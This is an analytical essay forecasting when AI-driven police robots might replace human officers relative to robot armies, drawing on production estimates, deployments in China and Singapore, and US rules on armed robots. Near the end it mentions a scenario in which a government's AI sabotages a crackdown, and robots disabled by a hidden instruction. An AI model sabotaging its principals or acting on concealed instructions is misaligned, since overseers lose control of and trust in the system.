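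Some forecasts about police don't involve AGI. The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028* reports that University of Delaware professor Ivan Sun expects police departments to use AI robots for basic patrols within two years. He expects chases and the use of force to follow, but thinks robots will assist officers rather than replace them. In 2017, Dubai's police said they wanted robots to make up a quarter of the force by 2030.

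### The same factories could supply both

Robot soldiers and robotic police would need similar motors, gears, batteries and control software. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) describes a single Chinese push to develop AI that acts through machines in the physical world. It lists five goals for the push, including economic growth and a stronger military. Policing isn't one of them, but police could buy the robots that result.

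Companies already market robots to both armies and police. Chinese firms showed humanoids for military and police use, including riot control, at a 2026 conference in Beijing, according to an AI-generated summary from the OECD, *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026).

Replacing police officers with robots would take only a small share of a large robot industry's output. The United States, for example, has about 752,000 full-time sworn officers. The table compares three replacement ratios, assuming factories make a million robots a month.

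| Robots per officer | Robots needed | Share of one year's output | Time needed if police get a tenth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every four officers | 188,000 | 1.6% | 2 months |
| One | 752,000 | 6.3% | 7.5 months |
| Two | 1.5 million | 12.5% | 15 months |

The first ratio is plausible if robots work almost all 168 hours of the week, about four times an officer's hours. The last ratio allows for robots that are charging or under repair, and for arrests that take more than one robot. At one robot per officer, 23 days of total output would be enough.

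However, the million robots a month in *AI 2027* include vehicles and machine tools. If only one in ten could do police work, replacing every officer one for one would take all the suitable robots made in seven and a half months, leaving none for the army during that time.

Competition with the army matters more when production is low. Suppose factories start at 50,000 suitable robots a year and double their output annually. If the army takes every robot until it has one for each of its 1.3 million active-duty troops, it finishes after about 4.3 years, and the police finish seven or eight months later. If the police go first, they finish after 3.5 years. On these assumptions, production alone separates the two dates by less than a year and a half, whichever force goes first. A much longer gap would have to come from design, law or politics.

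A government might not need separate police robots to control its people, because it could order robot soldiers to guard buildings, enforce a curfew or clear a square. China's People's Armed Police already combines domestic security with a wartime role. American law generally bars federal troops from ordinary policing, but the president can use exceptions such as the Insurrection Act.

Soldiers can't easily take over all police work. A robot that can hold a bridge may be useless at calming a family argument or finding out who burgled a shop. An estimate for robot armies is therefore a better guide to when machines could suppress a revolt than to when they could replace ordinary police.

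### Why police robots might come first

Police rarely face heavy weapons or radio jamming, and a police robot in a city could be charged and repaired nearby. It could also use wheels on paved streets, so its body could be simpler than a robot soldier's.

Mistakes and breakdowns are also less dangerous in some police jobs than in war. An officer can take over from a traffic robot that stops working, but the enemy may get through if a robot guarding a trench fails.

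A ruler who mainly feared protests in the capital could also start with far fewer machines than an army needs, just as a coup might need only thousands.

### Why they might come later

A robot that handcuffs a struggling person needs much better hands, and more careful control of its strength, than a robot soldier with a mounted gun. Soldiers can often destroy what they are fighting, but police usually have to take people alive and, if possible, unhurt, including people who are drunk, ill or very young.

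Police also have to judge whether they have good reason to search or arrest someone. AGI could probably learn the law better than most officers, but courts would still have to decide whether a machine's suspicion is enough for an arrest, how a defendant can challenge the machine's account, and who is responsible if it injures someone. Better AI could help lawyers argue these cases, but judges and legislators would determine how quickly they were resolved.

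Congress can fund a million military robots in one budget, but America's police work for thousands of separate employers. If a tenth of the agencies without robots adopted them each year, half would still have none after six and a half years. Money might not be the main problem, because 752,000 robots at $30,000 each would cost about $23 billion. Persuading so many councils, sheriffs and voters would take longer than finding the money.

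### What police robots do now

*Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a law paper, divides police work into first response, use of force, law enforcement and proactive policing, such as patrols. Most of the newest robots patrol, watch people and give warnings, while humans still make the arrests.

The Chinese city of Hangzhou has had 15 traffic robots since May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes wheeled machines 1.88 metres tall that signal to traffic and warn people who ride without a helmet. They work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., moving between set positions without remote control, while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. They have no guns and can't arrest anyone. Popa's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026) also reports that enforcement stays with human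 officers.

SUPCON, which makes the robots, said in August that nearly 50 were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. The number would have to double about every two months, though from a tiny base.

Hangzhou's traffic police say the robots had deterred more than 230,000 violations by September, according to LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026). If all 15 worked every day, each robot deterred about ten an hour. The police also say the robots cut the pressure on officers by 30–50% at main junctions in peak hours. Reuters couldn't verify similar figures from SUPCON. Even if the figures are right, they show that a robot can take over part of one job, which is much less than replacing an officer.

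SUPCON claims that its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. An error rate of up to one in twenty might be acceptable for polite reminders, but if the robots made 230,000 arrests, up to 11,500 would be wrongful.

The Bantian area of Shenzhen, China, has also opened a robotic police station with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol vehicles, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols*. The authorities say the robots are meant to assist officers. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, reports that a humanoid 1.78 metres tall patrolled preset routes at the marathon on 1 November. China also plans to use humanoids to help with inspections at border crossings with Vietnam, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай използва AI роботи за управление на трафика и пешеходното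 движение*.

Singapore is closer to letting robots use force. In September 2026 the Singapore Prison Service (2026) introduced PROTECT, a robot that patrols set routes by itself and sends live video to a control centre. If inmates disobey an order, an officer at the centre decides whether to set off the robot's acoustic device, light device or irritant spray, and remains responsible for their use.

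This robot already combines autonomous patrol with weapons. If AGI could make the officer's decision well, the prison service might need only new software and a change in the rules to remove the officer. But prisons are unusually easy places to do this because the buildings are closed and staff already control where people go.

Singapore also has a public safety robotics programme that doesn't depend on the army. In *Launch of AI TechXplore*, a speech she gave as minister for digital development, Teo promised S$100 million to support a humanoid centre for the police, prisons and emergency services. With a separate programme like this, police robots could arrive before military ones, or after them if the army had more money.

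The Star's *Singapore's Home Team humanoid robots to be deployed by mid-2027* (2025) reported that the programme's humanoids would start firefighting and rescue work as early as mid-2027. CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026) gave a target of 2028 for humanoids that help with dangerous police work and prison duties. The programme may have slipped, or the later date may be for a second stage, since the tasks differ.

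Public opinion has already slowed the adoption of police robots in the United States. New York's police suspended their robot dog in 2021 after it unsettled residents, according to Arizmendi's *New Robotic Cops Patrolling in NYC*. They later brought it back and use it to investigate suspicious packages, according to Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*.

Robot makers have been interested in the Gulf because its heat is hard on traffic officers. But an executive at the Chinese robot maker AiMOGA told Reuters that exporting police robots is more complicated than exporting cars. Each country's police would have to connect the robots to their own computer systems, and the maker would need certificates and have to follow data-protection rules. Armed robots will probably have to meet more requirements than these unarmed traffic robots.

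### Rules on armed police robots

In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb attached to a remote-controlled robot to kill a man suspected of shooting five officers dead. EFF, a digital rights group, wants police banned from arming any robot, whether or not a person controls it. When it called for the ban, EFF had not yet seen autonomous armed robots in domestic policing.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in 2022 to let police robots use deadly force against an imminent threat when other options had run out, according to GunsAmerica's *Killer Robots! San Francisco to Unleash RoboCop Prototype on the Public*. After protests, the board reversed its decision the following week.

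A 2021 state law requires Californian police to get approval from their local government to use robots of this kind, so the same argument could happen in one city after another. Other states have different rules. North Dakota, for example, passed a law in 2015 that banned lethal weapons on police drones but left less lethal ones legal.

These rules cover robots that people control. A robot that decided for itself when to use force would probably face more opposition, even if it made fewer mistakes than human officers. Voters might accept robots that patrol and give directions years before they accept robots that can detain people, and some voters might never accept robots that detain.

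### Democracies and authoritarian states

An authoritarian ruler could skip many of these arguments. He could tell the courts to allow robotic police and order every city to buy the same model. He would also have a stronger motive than most elected leaders, since human officers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

China's police robots have so far spread city by city. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe a similar approach in Chinese industrial policy, where local governments test an idea before Beijing expands it nationwide. Local trials can take years, but a national order could then spread the robots much faster than thousands of American agencies would adopt them.

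A ruler would still have to trust the robots. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030, and the government's AI sabotages the crackdown. Human police can switch sides too, but usually not all at once. A cautious ruler might therefore keep some human officers, or use robots from several suppliers so that one hidden instruction couldn't disable them all. Either precaution would delay the full replacement of human police.

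In a democracy facing a foreign threat, robot soldiers would probably come before robots that arrest people, perhaps by five years or more. That figure is a rough judgement based on how many agencies, courts and voters would have to agree. In an authoritarian state, the gap could be less than a year, and a ruler who feared his own people more than an invasion might deploy the police robots first.
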